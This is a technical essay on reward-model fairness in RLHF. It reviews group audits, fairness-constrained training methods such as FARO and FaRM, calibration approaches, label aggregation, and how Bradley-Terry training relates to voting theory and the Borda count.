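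Tastes also differ. Kirk and colleagues found that ratings differed between individuals even on prompts that several people had asked in nearly the same words, such as whether God exists. In the survey, the importance participants gave to safety varied strongly by gender (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ in Li and colleagues' test). Yet gender has some of the smallest agreement gaps, which fits the earlier finding that accuracy parity can hold between groups that want different things. To separate the effects of taste and topic, an auditor could compare groups within topics, or have members of every group rate the same responses.

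Li and colleagues suspect that the location gaps arise because some regions supply more of the paid labelers. They can't check this, since the training data don't record who the labelers were. Kirk and colleagues tested a similar mechanism more directly. They drew 100 participants from a narrow group, chose the language model those participants rated highest on average, and measured how much everyone else liked it. Drawing only men, only White people or only people aged 45 and over tended to lower the ratings from people outside the group. In the American sample, even the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it was among the models shown.

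### Average rewards

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, tested reward models on prompts that differed between groups. They argue that people from different groups ask different questions, so a test that swaps "he" for "she" in one prompt misses much of how a chatbot might serve them unequally. They used eight research fields, including physics, economics and computer science, as stand-ins for social groups, and took 2,000 paper abstracts from each. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the response was the paper's actual abstract. Eight reward models scored these abstracts.

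Their criterion requires the average reward to be about the same for every group. They call this demographic parity, but it is a weaker form because it compares only averages, not whole distributions. They also assume that all the abstracts are equally good. If that is true, every case is positive, and the criterion is also the balance condition for positive cases.

All eight reward models failed, with statistically significant differences in average reward between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields in each model. With 16,000 abstracts, however, even small differences are significant. The reported F-statistics imply that an abstract's field explains 3% to 18% of the variance in reward, depending on the model.

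Unequal averages don't show that a reward model ranks any group's responses unfairly. Suppose a developer adds 3 to the reward of every response to a physics prompt. The average for physics rises by 3, but the differences between responses to the same prompt stay the same, and so do the training loss, the predicted preferences and the response selected by best-of-N sampling. The best policy under the standard objective also stays the same, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives. A model could also give every field the same average and still rank all the physics responses backwards. The benchmark has only one response per prompt, so it can't detect this.

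Each field's average reward matters when a filter applies one cut-off to all prompts, because the filter would keep more abstracts from the fields with high averages.

Song and colleagues also report that the best reward models are the fairest. They base this on the largest difference between two fields' averages, divided by the mean reward. This ratio depends on where zero falls on the reward scale, which is arbitrary. If the averages run from 1 to 2 with a mean of 1.5, the ratio is 67%, and adding 10 to every reward lowers it to 9%. For one model the ratio is negative. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which ranked first on the benchmark they used to measure quality, has a ratio of only 12%. But its F-statistic, which does not depend on the zero point, is the second highest of the eight models.

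In a second test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as members of different groups, then compared the average rewards. This avoids the zero-point problem because every group's responses answer the same questions. Non-religious answers averaged −6.3, Muslim ones −7.1 and Buddhist ones −7.2. Such differences can affect rankings, but the opinions come from language models imitating Muslims or Buddhists.

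Li and colleagues also scored real statements about civic values from several countries, and took the results as confirmation that reward models have regional preferences. These results only partly agree with those from the simulated answers. Simulated answers from Northern America, which includes Canada, received some of the highest rewards, but the real Canadian statements received some of the lowest.

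### The same items in two dialects

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the dialect of a text, but not its content, affects how reward models score it. They used 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response, and translated them with rule-based software into African American Language, also known as African American English. They then measured how often 17 reward models still gave the chosen response the higher score.

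Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one item, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. One model scored a refusal higher than a response that gave out a PIN when the question was in White Mainstream English, the study's term for the standard variety, but reversed that ranking when the question read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

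This is also a test of accuracy parity, but the groups are defined by the language of the text. Differences in topic can't explain the result, since both versions of an item have the same content, but the translation might. African American linguistics students rated the method for changing spellings 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so part of the drop in accuracy could be due to odd text in general. A control with equally odd spellings that belong to no dialect would show how large that part is.

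Results on human-written text give some reason for this doubt. On the machine translations, all 17 models gave higher rewards to the standard version. On 2,365 pairs with human translations, six models gave higher rewards to the standard version, nine gave higher rewards to the African American Language version, and two showed no significant difference. But those texts came mostly from Twitter, and the models scored them without a prompt, which they were not trained to do.

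Mire and colleagues also held a prompt in African American Language fixed and compared the two versions of the response. All 17 models preferred the standard English version, so training a policy against them would push it to answer in standard English. Whether that is unwelcome depends on what speakers of African American Language want, which the study did not measure. The paper cites research in which these speakers found a chatbot that used African American Language less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

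### Comparisons with opinion surveys

Only one of the four studies compares reward models with opinion surveys. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models 493 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. A reward model doesn't answer questions, so Yang scored each possible answer and converted the scores into shares:

share of answer c = e^(r(q, c)) / (sum of e^(r(q, c′)) over all answers c′ to question q)

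Yang compared these shares with the actual answers of 60 demographic groups. For answers on a scale, Yang used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Yang rescaled it so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible match.

How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, with scores from 0.73 to 0.93 on a similar test with PRISM. But the models largely matched the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The correlation was highest for income (0.91) and close to zero for citizenship (0.05). The best-matched groups were Americans from the South and people with less formal education.

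The size of the differences in reward complicates both findings. If a group splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, a reward model that scores both answers equally gets 0.9. A model that correctly scores the majority answer higher, but by enough to give it a 95% share, gets only 0.65. A high score may therefore reflect small differences in reward more than shared opinions. The same effect could make different models rank the groups similarly, since a model that gives answers nearly equal shares will always be closest to the groups whose opinions are most divided. Comparing each group with a uniform distribution would show how much of the ranking this explains.

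Yang also tried to steer the models by describing a person from the target group in the prompt. This had little effect, and most models matched the group better without the description.

### Calibration within annotator groups

None of the four audits checks whether a reward model's predicted probabilities are right for each group. A reward model could predict 75% of each group's choices correctly, with an average confidence of 75% for the first group and 95% for the second. Accuracy parity would hold, but the model would be badly overconfident about the second group. This overconfidence would affect reinforcement learning, which depends on the size of reward differences.

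Searches of arXiv turned up no audit of a reward model's calibration within annotator groups, though one may exist. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) notes that very few works had studied the calibration of reward models. It measures calibration error for whole datasets and warns against using the probability of the chosen response as the prediction, which is the same mistake as listing the winner first. Raj's study comes closest, but it fits a line to each person's ratings and doesn't test predicted choices. Bisharat and colleagues compared calibration for men and women, but they studied an irony classifier. Their main corpus, on cyberbullying, has five labels per comment and no record of who gave them.

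PRISM already contains the data for such an audit. An auditor could shuffle the pairs, sort them into ten bins by predicted probability, and compare each bin's average prediction with the share of pairs in which the group preferred the first response. The 114 participants from Africa supplied roughly 4,900 pairs, or 490 per bin, so the standard error in each bin would be about 2 percentage points if the pairs are independent. For the three Sikh participants, it would be about 13 points. The same calculation would also give the average scores for the balance conditions.

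| Audit | What it compares | Whose group | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, PRISM choices | Share of choices the model predicts | Annotators, who are also the users | Accuracy parity |
| Li and colleagues, simulated answers | Average reward | People whose views the text is meant to express | Equal averages, a weak form of independence |
| Song and colleagues | Average reward for different prompts | Users, with research fields as stand-ins | Equal averages; balance for positive cases if all abstracts are equally good |
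| Mire and colleagues, RewardBench | Accuracy on the same items in two dialects | Speakers of the dialect in the text | Accuracy parity |
| Mire and colleagues, paired responses | Reward for the same response in two dialects | Speakers of the dialect in the text | Equal averages for matched content |
| Yang | Shares implied by rewards and survey answers | Survey respondents | None of the standard criteria |
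| No audit found | Predicted probabilities and actual choices | Annotators | Calibration within groups, sufficiency, and balance or separation of the predicted probabilities |

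## Training a reward model under fairness constraints

When an audit shows that a reward model fits one group better than another, developers can alter the labels before training, change the training loss, or correct the trained model's predictions. The most detailed proposal for changing the loss is Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO), which Choi and colleagues presented in February 2026.

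### How FARO works

FARO adds two attributes to each comparison in the preference data. The sensitive attribute S, such as gender, should make no difference to how well the model works. The unrestricted attribute U, such as age, may make a difference. The main loss is still the Bradley-Terry loss. Let P be the probability that the model gives to the response the annotator chose:

P = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

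The developer picks one criterion, and FARO then requires an average of P to be nearly equal across groups.

| Criterion | What must be nearly equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The average of P |
| Equalized odds | The average of P among pairs the model ranks correctly, and its average among pairs the model ranks incorrectly |
| Counterfactual fairness | The average of P among cases with the same value of U |

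Counterfactual fairness usually concerns what would have happened if the same person had belonged to another group. FARO's version does not consider this, and Choi and colleagues also call it conditional fairness in an earlier draft, which is a more accurate name. All three criteria use P instead of the share of correctly ranked pairs because that share changes in jumps, and gradient descent requires a quantity that changes smoothly.

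With ten groups, there are 45 pairs of groups to compare. FARO picks one group as an anchor and compares only the other nine with it. If q₁ is the anchor's average and qᵢ is another group's, the constraint is

|q₁ − qᵢ| ≤ γᵢ

where the developer sets the tolerance γᵢ. If every group is within 0.02 of the anchor, no two groups can be more than 0.04 apart.

To enforce the constraints, FARO uses a Lagrangian, which adds a penalty to the loss for each constraint:

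loss + Σ λⱼ · (violation of constraint j)

Training minimizes this sum over the reward model's weights and maximizes it over the penalty rates λⱼ, which can't be negative. It alternates between the two:

1. Set every λⱼ to zero.
2. Train a reward model from random weights on the loss plus the penalties, until the total nearly stops changing.
3. Raise λⱼ for each constraint the model violates. Lower it, but not below zero, for each constraint the model satisfies with room to spare.
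4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then average the weights of the resulting models.

Choi and colleagues prove that the final model violates the constraints by at most a small amount. Part of this amount shrinks with more computation. The rest is proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of cases in the smallest group and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the smallest groups. For example, the three Sikh participants in PRISM supplied about 140 comparisons. With n = 140 and δ = 5%, the expression equals about 0.15, before any constant factor.

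The proof also assumes convexity, which neural networks lack. In a convex problem, the average of several solutions is at least as good as those solutions are on average. But averaging the weights of networks trained from different random starts can produce a network that works much worse than any of them. A more practical alternative, from the earlier draft, is to keep the model from whichever round does best on validation data.

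### What the parity constraint asks for

FARO's data list the chosen response first, so its demographic parity compares how well the model predicts each group's choices, as measured by the average of P. If the responses are in random order instead, a group's average score is this same average when the annotator prefers the first response and 1 minus it otherwise. FARO's demographic parity is therefore equivalent to the two balance conditions on randomly ordered pairs.

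For randomly ordered pairs, calibration within groups and balance are compatible only if the groups are equally predictable. Otherwise, achieving balance with FARO requires some loss of calibration. Suppose two equally large groups write different prompts, so the model can treat them differently. In each of group A's pairs, 90% of the group prefer the same response, compared with 70% in group B's pairs. An ordinary reward model gives the majority response a probability of 0.9 for group A and 0.7 for group B, so the averages of P are 0.82 and 0.58. If we minimize the same loss but require equal averages, the probabilities become 0.646 for group A and 0.792 for group B, and both averages are about 0.62.

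The constrained model ranks every pair as before, so its accuracy is still 90% for group A and 70% for group B. But it underestimates how much members of group A agree with each other and overestimates how much members of group B do. In reinforcement learning, the policy would then get its strongest signal from group B, whose members agree less.

### Results on three tests

Choi and colleagues first tested FARO on census data, where the task is to predict whether a person has a job. They then trained reward models on PRISM, starting from three small language models, and tested them on two benchmarks.

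BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". A bias score of zero means a model's errors don't lean toward the stereotype. HolisticBias prompts mention many kinds of identity. The original language model wrote ten responses to each, and the reward model picked one. Another model then scored the chosen response's toxicity. The ratio in the table is that score divided by the toxicity of responses sampled without picking.

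| Measure (lower is better) | Baseline | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment: parity gap | 0.037 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| Employment: equalized odds gap | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.073 | 0.105 |
| Employment: counterfactual gap | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.067 | 0.042 |
| Employment: calibration error | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| BBQ bias, Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
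| BBQ bias, Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| BBQ bias, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| HolisticBias ratio, Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| HolisticBias ratio, Phi-3-Mini | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| HolisticBias ratio, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

No constraint does best on every test. On the employment data, each constraint reduces the gap it targets more than the others do. Equalized odds reduces BBQ bias least for all three models, but it gives the lowest toxicity ratio on HolisticBias for Gemma and Phi. For Qwen, the ratio under demographic parity is only 0.005 lower than under equalized odds. A developer who used BBQ to choose a constraint would therefore reject equalized odds, despite its results on HolisticBias.

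The constraints caused little or no loss of accuracy. On the employment data, accuracy was 87.7% for the baseline and between 88.4% and 88.9% under the constraints, with margins of error of up to 1.9 points. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, it changed by at most 1.3 points for Gemma and Qwen and rose by 2 to 4 points for Phi. The equalized odds result is less certain, because the baseline's gap of 0.112 is smaller than its margin of error of 0.132.

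It is harder to tell how much the constraints contributed to the BBQ results. The baseline is the original language model, and Gemma's baseline scores come from an earlier report. A reward model trained on PRISM without constraints would be a better comparison, since training on PRISM might reduce bias by itself.

The groups also differ between training and testing. PRISM's groups are the people who rated the responses, while BBQ's are the people described in the questions. Predicting male and female raters' choices equally well does not obviously make a model less likely to stereotype women. The HolisticBias ratio doesn't compare groups, because it averages toxicity over all prompts.

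### Calibrated and fair at once

Choi and colleagues argue that a good reward model ranks responses correctly, estimates the strength of preferences accurately (calibration) and is fair, and that FARO achieves all three. This is consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, because the calibration and the equalized odds that Choi and colleagues report both differ from the theorem's conditions.

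Choi and colleagues measure calibration error over all the groups together, whereas the theorem concerns calibration within each group. They report it only for the employment data, not for the reward models they trained on PRISM. On the employment data, the demographic parity constraint reduces the average gap between predicted and observed rates only slightly, from 11.5 percentage points to 10.5, and the constrained model's predictions miss by 44 points in the worst bin. With errors of this size and a remaining equalized odds gap of 0.073, the approximate version of the theorem rules out very little.

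In the reward models, equalized odds conditions on whether the model ranked the pair correctly. The earlier draft conditioned on the human preference, which is constant when the chosen response is always listed first. The new criterion compares how confident the model is when it is right and when it is wrong, but not how often it is wrong.

A model can satisfy this criterion and have no pooled calibration error while being much less accurate for one group. Suppose it always gives a probability of 0.8 to the response it ranks higher. It ranks 95% of group A's pairs correctly and 65% of group B's, and the groups are equally large. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so its pooled calibration is perfect. P averages 0.8 for correctly ranked pairs and 0.2 for incorrectly ranked ones in both groups, so FARO's equalized odds gap is zero. But the model makes seven times as many errors for group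 B as for group A, and it is miscalibrated by 15 points within each group.

Calibration within groups would rule this example out. Let k₁ be the average of P among correctly ranked pairs and k₀ its average among incorrectly ranked ones. For a calibrated score, it follows from the definitions that

accuracy = (1 − k₀) / (2 − k₁ − k₀)

If k₁ and k₀ are the same in both groups, accuracy must also be the same. FARO's equalized odds and calibration within groups are therefore compatible only when the model is equally accurate for every group, and a constraint on confidence can't guarantee equal accuracy.

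### From a fair reward to a fair policy

Users see the policy's responses, so a constraint on the reward model matters only if it affects the policy. Choi and colleagues state a theorem that fairness transfers from the reward model to the policy. It concerns two policies trained with the same reference model and KL penalty β, one against an ordinary reward model and the other against a FARO model. According to the theorem, the FARO-trained policy's fairness violation exceeds the other policy's by at most FARO's slack.

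The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the standard objective, at which the policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(reference model's probability) × e^(r/β)

A smaller fairness violation in the reward model doesn't guarantee a smaller violation in the policy, because the policy also depends on the reference model, which may already favour one group. The proof relies on the fact that larger differences in reward produce larger differences in the policy's probabilities, which isn't enough to establish that guarantee.

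The example with groups A and B shows how the conclusion can fail. Suppose each prompt has two possible responses and β = 1. The reference model writes the response that group A prefers 20% of the time and the one that group B prefers 50% of the time. With the ordinary reward model, these shares rise to 69% and 70%, because its larger reward differences for group A offset the reference model's bias. With the constrained model, they rise to 31% and 79%. The constraint reduces the gap in the reward model's averages from 0.24 to zero but widens the gap between the policy's shares from 1 to 48 percentage points.

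The transfer holds exactly under one measure of the policy. This measure is β times the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference in this measure equals the difference in reward. Choi and colleagues use this measure when they adapt FARO to methods that train the policy without a separate reward model. But it captures only how training changed the policy, and the responses users receive also depend on the reference model.

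Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model with desirable aggregation properties does not necessarily produce a policy that has them. They add that when the KL penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can shift a lot of probability, so policy training can magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model.

Choi and colleagues also bound how much fairness can deteriorate during training:

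policy's violation ≤ reference model's violation + √(2 · KL)

A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 0.5. Picking the best of ten responses, as in the HolisticBias test, already gives a divergence of about 1.4.

The benchmark results in the table don't test the transfer theorem, because the reward models only scored given answers or picked among samples. A direct test would train two policies with reinforcement learning, one with FARO and one without, and compare how much each group likes their responses.

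### Equal rewards for different groups' answers

Li and colleagues, whose audit used PRISM, propose a simpler method called Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). It starts with a finished reward model and the simulated group answers from their second test. Fine-tuning then pushes the rewards of two groups' answers to the same question toward each other by minimizing

(1 − λ) · average of [r(x, answer 1) − r(x, answer 2)]² + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

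The last term measures how far the weights θ have moved from their original values θ₀. The model doesn't change when λ = 1, while at λ = 0 a useless model that gives every response the same reward is optimal.

Li and colleagues tested FaRM on two reward models. The agreement gap is their accuracy parity measure, averaged over nine traits. The last four rows are scores on standard reward model tests.

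| | Gemma 2B before | Gemma 2B after | Llama 3B before | Llama 3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement gap (points) | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Mean squared reward difference | 0.53 | 0.08 | 2.67 | 0.45 |
| Chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Hard chat | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

The agreement gap fell by more than 40% in both models, and test scores dropped by an average of 4.6 points for Gemma and 8.6 for Llama. Li and colleagues call this a slight compromise, but an 11-point drop on hard chat questions is large compared with a 2.4-point reduction in the gap.

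The agreement gaps are also hard to interpret at this size. For the six traits in the previous section's table, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of about 3 points, so FaRM may have removed nearly all of the real gap. But a model that ranked responses at random would also have a gap of about 3 points. Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for groups the original models fitted badly and fell slightly for some they fitted well. Each group's agreement rate before and after FaRM would be more informative than the gap alone.

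The squared difference also depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by 2.5 would reduce it by 84%, about as much as FaRM did, without changing any rankings. Equal rewards may also be the wrong target for a given pair, since one simulated answer might be more accurate or better written than the other. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic pairs may not reflect real conflicts of values.

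### Calibration on many overlapping groups

FARO and FaRM are both meant to equalize some quantity across groups. Multicalibration instead requires a score to be calibrated within many groups at once, including groups that overlap. For example, a comparison of two medical answers of very different lengths would belong to both a "medical" group and a "large difference in length" group, and the score would have to be calibrated in each. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models (2026)* describes the limiting case, in which every input is its own group and the only multicalibrated score is the true probability for each input.

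The classical procedure finds a group and a range of scores where the predictions are wrong on average, shifts those predictions by the average error, and repeats. A shift for one group can introduce errors in an overlapping group, but the procedure still ends because each shift reduces the overall mean squared error. If the predictions for 10% of cases are 0.2 too low on average, correcting them reduces the mean squared error by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. The mean squared error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most 250 corrections of that size.

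*A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026) applies this idea to LLM judges, which are language models that developers prompt to pick the better of two responses. Such judges tend to favour responses in a certain position, longer responses, and responses from their own model family. The method, CaLLM, treats each bias as miscalibration in a group of comparisons. Let f(X) be the judge's probability that a human prefers the first response, Y the human's actual choice, and g(X) an indicator that equals 1 if the comparison X belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. For every group g and every range of scores I, the requirement is

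|E[(Y − f(X)) · g(X) · 1{f(X) in I}]| ≤ α · τ

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, α is a tolerance, and τ adjusts for the sampling noise expected in that group.

Every comparison has a first and a second response, so position can define groups of comparisons only relative to some other ordering of the responses. For position bias, the researchers order each pair alphabetically by the names of the models that wrote the responses, then group the comparisons by whether the judge saw the alphabetically earlier one first. The same issue arose with refusals and compliant responses, where shuffling each pair hid errors in opposite directions.

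CaLLM's calibration algorithm uses the judge's score and a numerical summary of how the two texts differ, and it doesn't require a list of the groups that matter. According to the main theorem, if the algorithm has corrected the errors visible in the summary, a group's remaining bias is small when the summary captures either the pattern of the judge's errors or who belongs to the group. If developers add group membership as an explicit input, the only bias left is what the calibration tolerance allows.

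The experiments used five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons. Without explicit groups, the median reduction in calibration error was about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family, while the best alternative methods achieved 36%, 22% and 31%. Naming the groups reduced the error for length by a further 32% on average. Better calibration within these groups didn't reduce accuracy, which rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the logarithmic loss fell by 24%.

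However, CaLLM corrects probabilities for pairs of responses, while a reward model assigns one score to each response. The corrected probabilities may not be consistent with any set of scores. For example, the first of three responses might beat the second 70% of the time, the second beat the third 70% of the time, and the third beat the first 60% of the time. A developer could still use such probabilities to compare responses directly, but would have to approximate them with scores to get a reward for the standard training objective.

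### When the group belongs to the annotator

CaLLM's groups are all functions of the input X, which consists of the prompt and the two responses. They can be defined by dialect, topic or the people a text is about, but not by who annotated it, because two annotators from different groups can judge the same X.

In the earlier example, 80% of group A and 20% of group B prefer the more detailed response in every pair, and the model predicts 50%. If the groups are equally large, this prediction is multicalibrated over every group that can be defined from the text, yet it is off by 30 percentage points for each annotator group. If the groups tend to write different prompts, the text contains some information about who is judging, and recalibration can remove part of the error, but it can't distinguish between annotators who judge the same pair.

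Annotator groups qualify once the group is an input. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, build such a model. Its groups may be demographic, or may consist of judgments that express similar values. The model learns a vector for each group and adds it to the vector that represents the text, so a response's reward r(y, S) depends on the group S. Their preference model also gives each group a temperature u:

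P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ((r(y₁, S) − r(y₂, S)) / u(S))

The group vectors allow different rankings, while the temperatures allow some groups to choose less consistently than others.

Parappan and Henao report better calibration across value groups than existing methods achieve, but their training objective enforces calibration only indirectly. For ratings, it includes a penalty that compares a group's rate of positive labels with the share of predictions above that rate. A calibrated model can fail this comparison. Suppose it predicts 90% for a fifth of the cases and 15% for the rest, and both predictions match the actual rates. Then 30% of the labels are positive, but only 20% of the predictions are above 30%. For preferences, the objective omits this penalty and relies on the vectors and temperatures.

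Some groups would also be hard to identify once the reward model is deployed. One version clusters annotators' written reasons for their judgments, and at test time it uses each judgment's written reason to choose its group. A reward model scoring a new response is given no such reason, so the developer would have to know or guess the user's values beforehand.

The extreme case treats each annotator as a separate group. Raj notes that standard training drops the annotator's identity and fits an average rater who may not match any actual annotator. Calibrating separately for each person would be unreliable when people supply only a few ratings, so Raj's method estimates each person's calibration line from their own ratings and then shrinks it toward the average line. The same technique could help with small demographic groups, for which FARO's guarantee is weak.

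### Constraining the labels instead

Developers can also intervene before training, when they combine several annotators' labels into one. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) study this step for yes-or-no labels. They divide the items being labeled into two groups, such as comments that mention a minority and comments that don't. Demographic parity requires the combined label to be positive equally often in both groups. They chose this criterion partly because it can be checked without the items' true labels, which nobody observes.

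Majority voting can enlarge a small bias. Suppose five annotators each independently label 50% of comments about a minority as toxic, but only 40% of other comments. The majority then labels 50% of comments about the minority as toxic and 32% of the others, so the gap grows from 10 points to 18. With 15 such annotators, the gap would be 29 points. Singer and colleagues prove an upper limit on this growth and find the same amplification in simulations with fewer than 15 annotators.

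As the number of competent annotators grows, the gap in the combined labels converges exponentially to the gap in the true labels. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the bound on the difference between the two gaps is about 2.6 percentage points for 50 annotators. Few preference datasets have close to 50 labels per item, and for five annotators the bound is above 100 points and therefore uninformative.

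The true labels may themselves differ between groups. If comments about a minority really are toxic more often, even perfect annotators will violate demographic parity. Singer and colleagues therefore offer a method, FairCrowd, that enforces a chosen limit on the gap. It estimates the probability that each item's true label is positive, then applies a different cut-off to each group:

cut-off = 1/2 ± β / (2 × the group's share of items)

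The sign is plus for one group and minus for the other, and β is the smallest correction that meets the limit. Items exactly at a cut-off may get a random label. If the groups are equally large and β is 0.1, the cut-offs are 0.6 and 0.4. Singer and colleagues prove that, given correct probabilities, this rule makes the fewest errors of any rule that meets the limit.

The tests of FairCrowd used three real datasets. In one, the members of each 20-person group predicted whether the same 50 defendants from the COMPAS data would reoffend. FairCrowd generally kept more accuracy than an existing method that flips labels until the fairness gap is small enough, especially under strict limits on the gap. On the COMPAS predictions, FairCrowd combined with majority voting met every limit with almost no loss of accuracy.

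For reward models, the method suits labels on single responses, such as "toxic" or "safe". When the labels instead compare responses presented in random order, demographic parity holds automatically, so there is nothing to correct. The method also doesn't address disagreement between groups of annotators, because it equalizes across groups of texts.

Using different cut-offs for different groups also changes what a reward model learns from the labels. Suppose the cut-off is 0.6 for comments about a minority and 0.4 for other comments. A comment about the minority that is 55% likely to be toxic is then labelled "not toxic", while another comment that is 45% likely to be toxic is labelled "toxic". A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will treat the second comment as worse, although the annotators' votes suggest the opposite. A developer who wants both parity and an accurate record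 of the votes could train the reward model on the original votes and apply the different cut-offs only when filtering.

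## Pooling preferences into one ranking and optimizing against it

A single reward model must give the responses to each prompt one ranking, even when annotators would rank them differently. This holds whatever constraints developers put on the labels or the loss. Voting theory studies how to combine conflicting rankings into one, and it has its own impossibility theorems, which are easy to confuse with those of algorithmic fairness.

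The fairness theorems concern the errors of one score, measured against one set of labels across at least two groups, and the main ones apply when base rates differ between groups. Voting theorems are about rules for combining rankings. They don't require groups or correct labels, and the best-known ones apply when voters rank three or more options. A reward model can therefore avoid one kind of conflict and still face the other. For example, if the responses in each comparison are in random order, base rates are equal across groups and an exception to the Kleinberg theorem applies, but the preferences may still not fit any single ranking.

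### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the most famous voting theorem around 1950. Several voters each rank at least three options, and a rule turns their rankings into one collective ranking. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule returns a ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Unanimity:** if every voter ranks A above B, so does the collective ranking.
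- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two. (This is unrelated to the fairness criterion of the same name.)
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no voter whose preferences the collective ranking always follows.

Arrow's requirement that the result be a ranking fits reward modeling exactly, because scores always rank the responses. His unanimity condition is also hard to reject. His unrestricted domain condition is stronger than some developers need, since opinions often have a structure. For example, if responses can be ordered from most cautious to most permissive, and each annotator prefers responses closer to their own position, majority voting among an odd number of annotators always produces a consistent ranking.

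Arrow's non-dictatorship condition is appropriate when annotators have authority of their own. If they only extend the designers' judgment to new cases, the designers' ranking is supposed to prevail, so Arrow's theorem is not an obstacle.

Of Arrow's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives fits reward modeling worst. It requires the ranking of A and B to depend only on how people rank those two, but preference data are sparse, so a reward model has to learn about A and B partly from their comparisons with other responses. If annotators are imperfect judges of the same quality, and A usually beats C while B usually loses to C, then A is probably better than B. But if annotators disagree about values, the same inference lets C influence the choice between A and B.

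### Bradley-Terry training as a Borda count

Bradley-Terry training pools annotators' preferences into one ranking. Suppose annotators compare every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share who prefer y to z. The Borda score of y is the average of P(y ≻ z) over the other responses z. With unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable reward for each response, Bradley-Terry training ranks the responses by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the result for RLHF.

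The proof takes two steps. Where the loss is lowest, its derivative with respect to each reward r(y) is zero, which gives

sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of P(y ≻ z)

The right side is the Borda score times the number of opponents. Adding 1/2 to both sides, to count y as tied with itself, makes the left side f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. The function f is the same for every y and increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

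Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A > B > C and the other 45% rank them B > C > A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But the Borda scores are 0.725 for B, 0.55 for A and 0.225 for C, so B gets the highest reward. If we set A's reward to 0, training gives B a reward of about 0.53 and C about −0.99.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 55% | 37% |
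| Prefer A to C | 55% | 73% |
| Prefer B to C | 100% | 82% |

The model's predictions are correct on average for each response but wrong for every pair. For example, it predicts that A wins 37% of comparisons in one pairing and 73% in the other, which average to the correct 55%. More data would not help, because these are already the best Bradley-Terry predictions.

B may be the right choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 45% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable responses, and that its critics object because this gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones.

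B's dependence on C is harder to defend. If annotators had compared only A and B, A would have won by 55 to 45. C changes the result even though everyone considers it worse than B. How much it matters depends on how often it appears. If responses like C make up a share c of the pool from which developers draw both sides of each comparison, then

Borda score of B − Borda score of A = 0.45c − 0.05(1 − c)

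This is positive when c is above 10%. A language model usually writes the responses in the pool, so the kinds of responses it tends to write can determine whether the majority's choice gets the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a partial remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, who give less weight to responses that have many near-duplicates in the pool. The weights depend on a measure of text similarity that developers have to choose.

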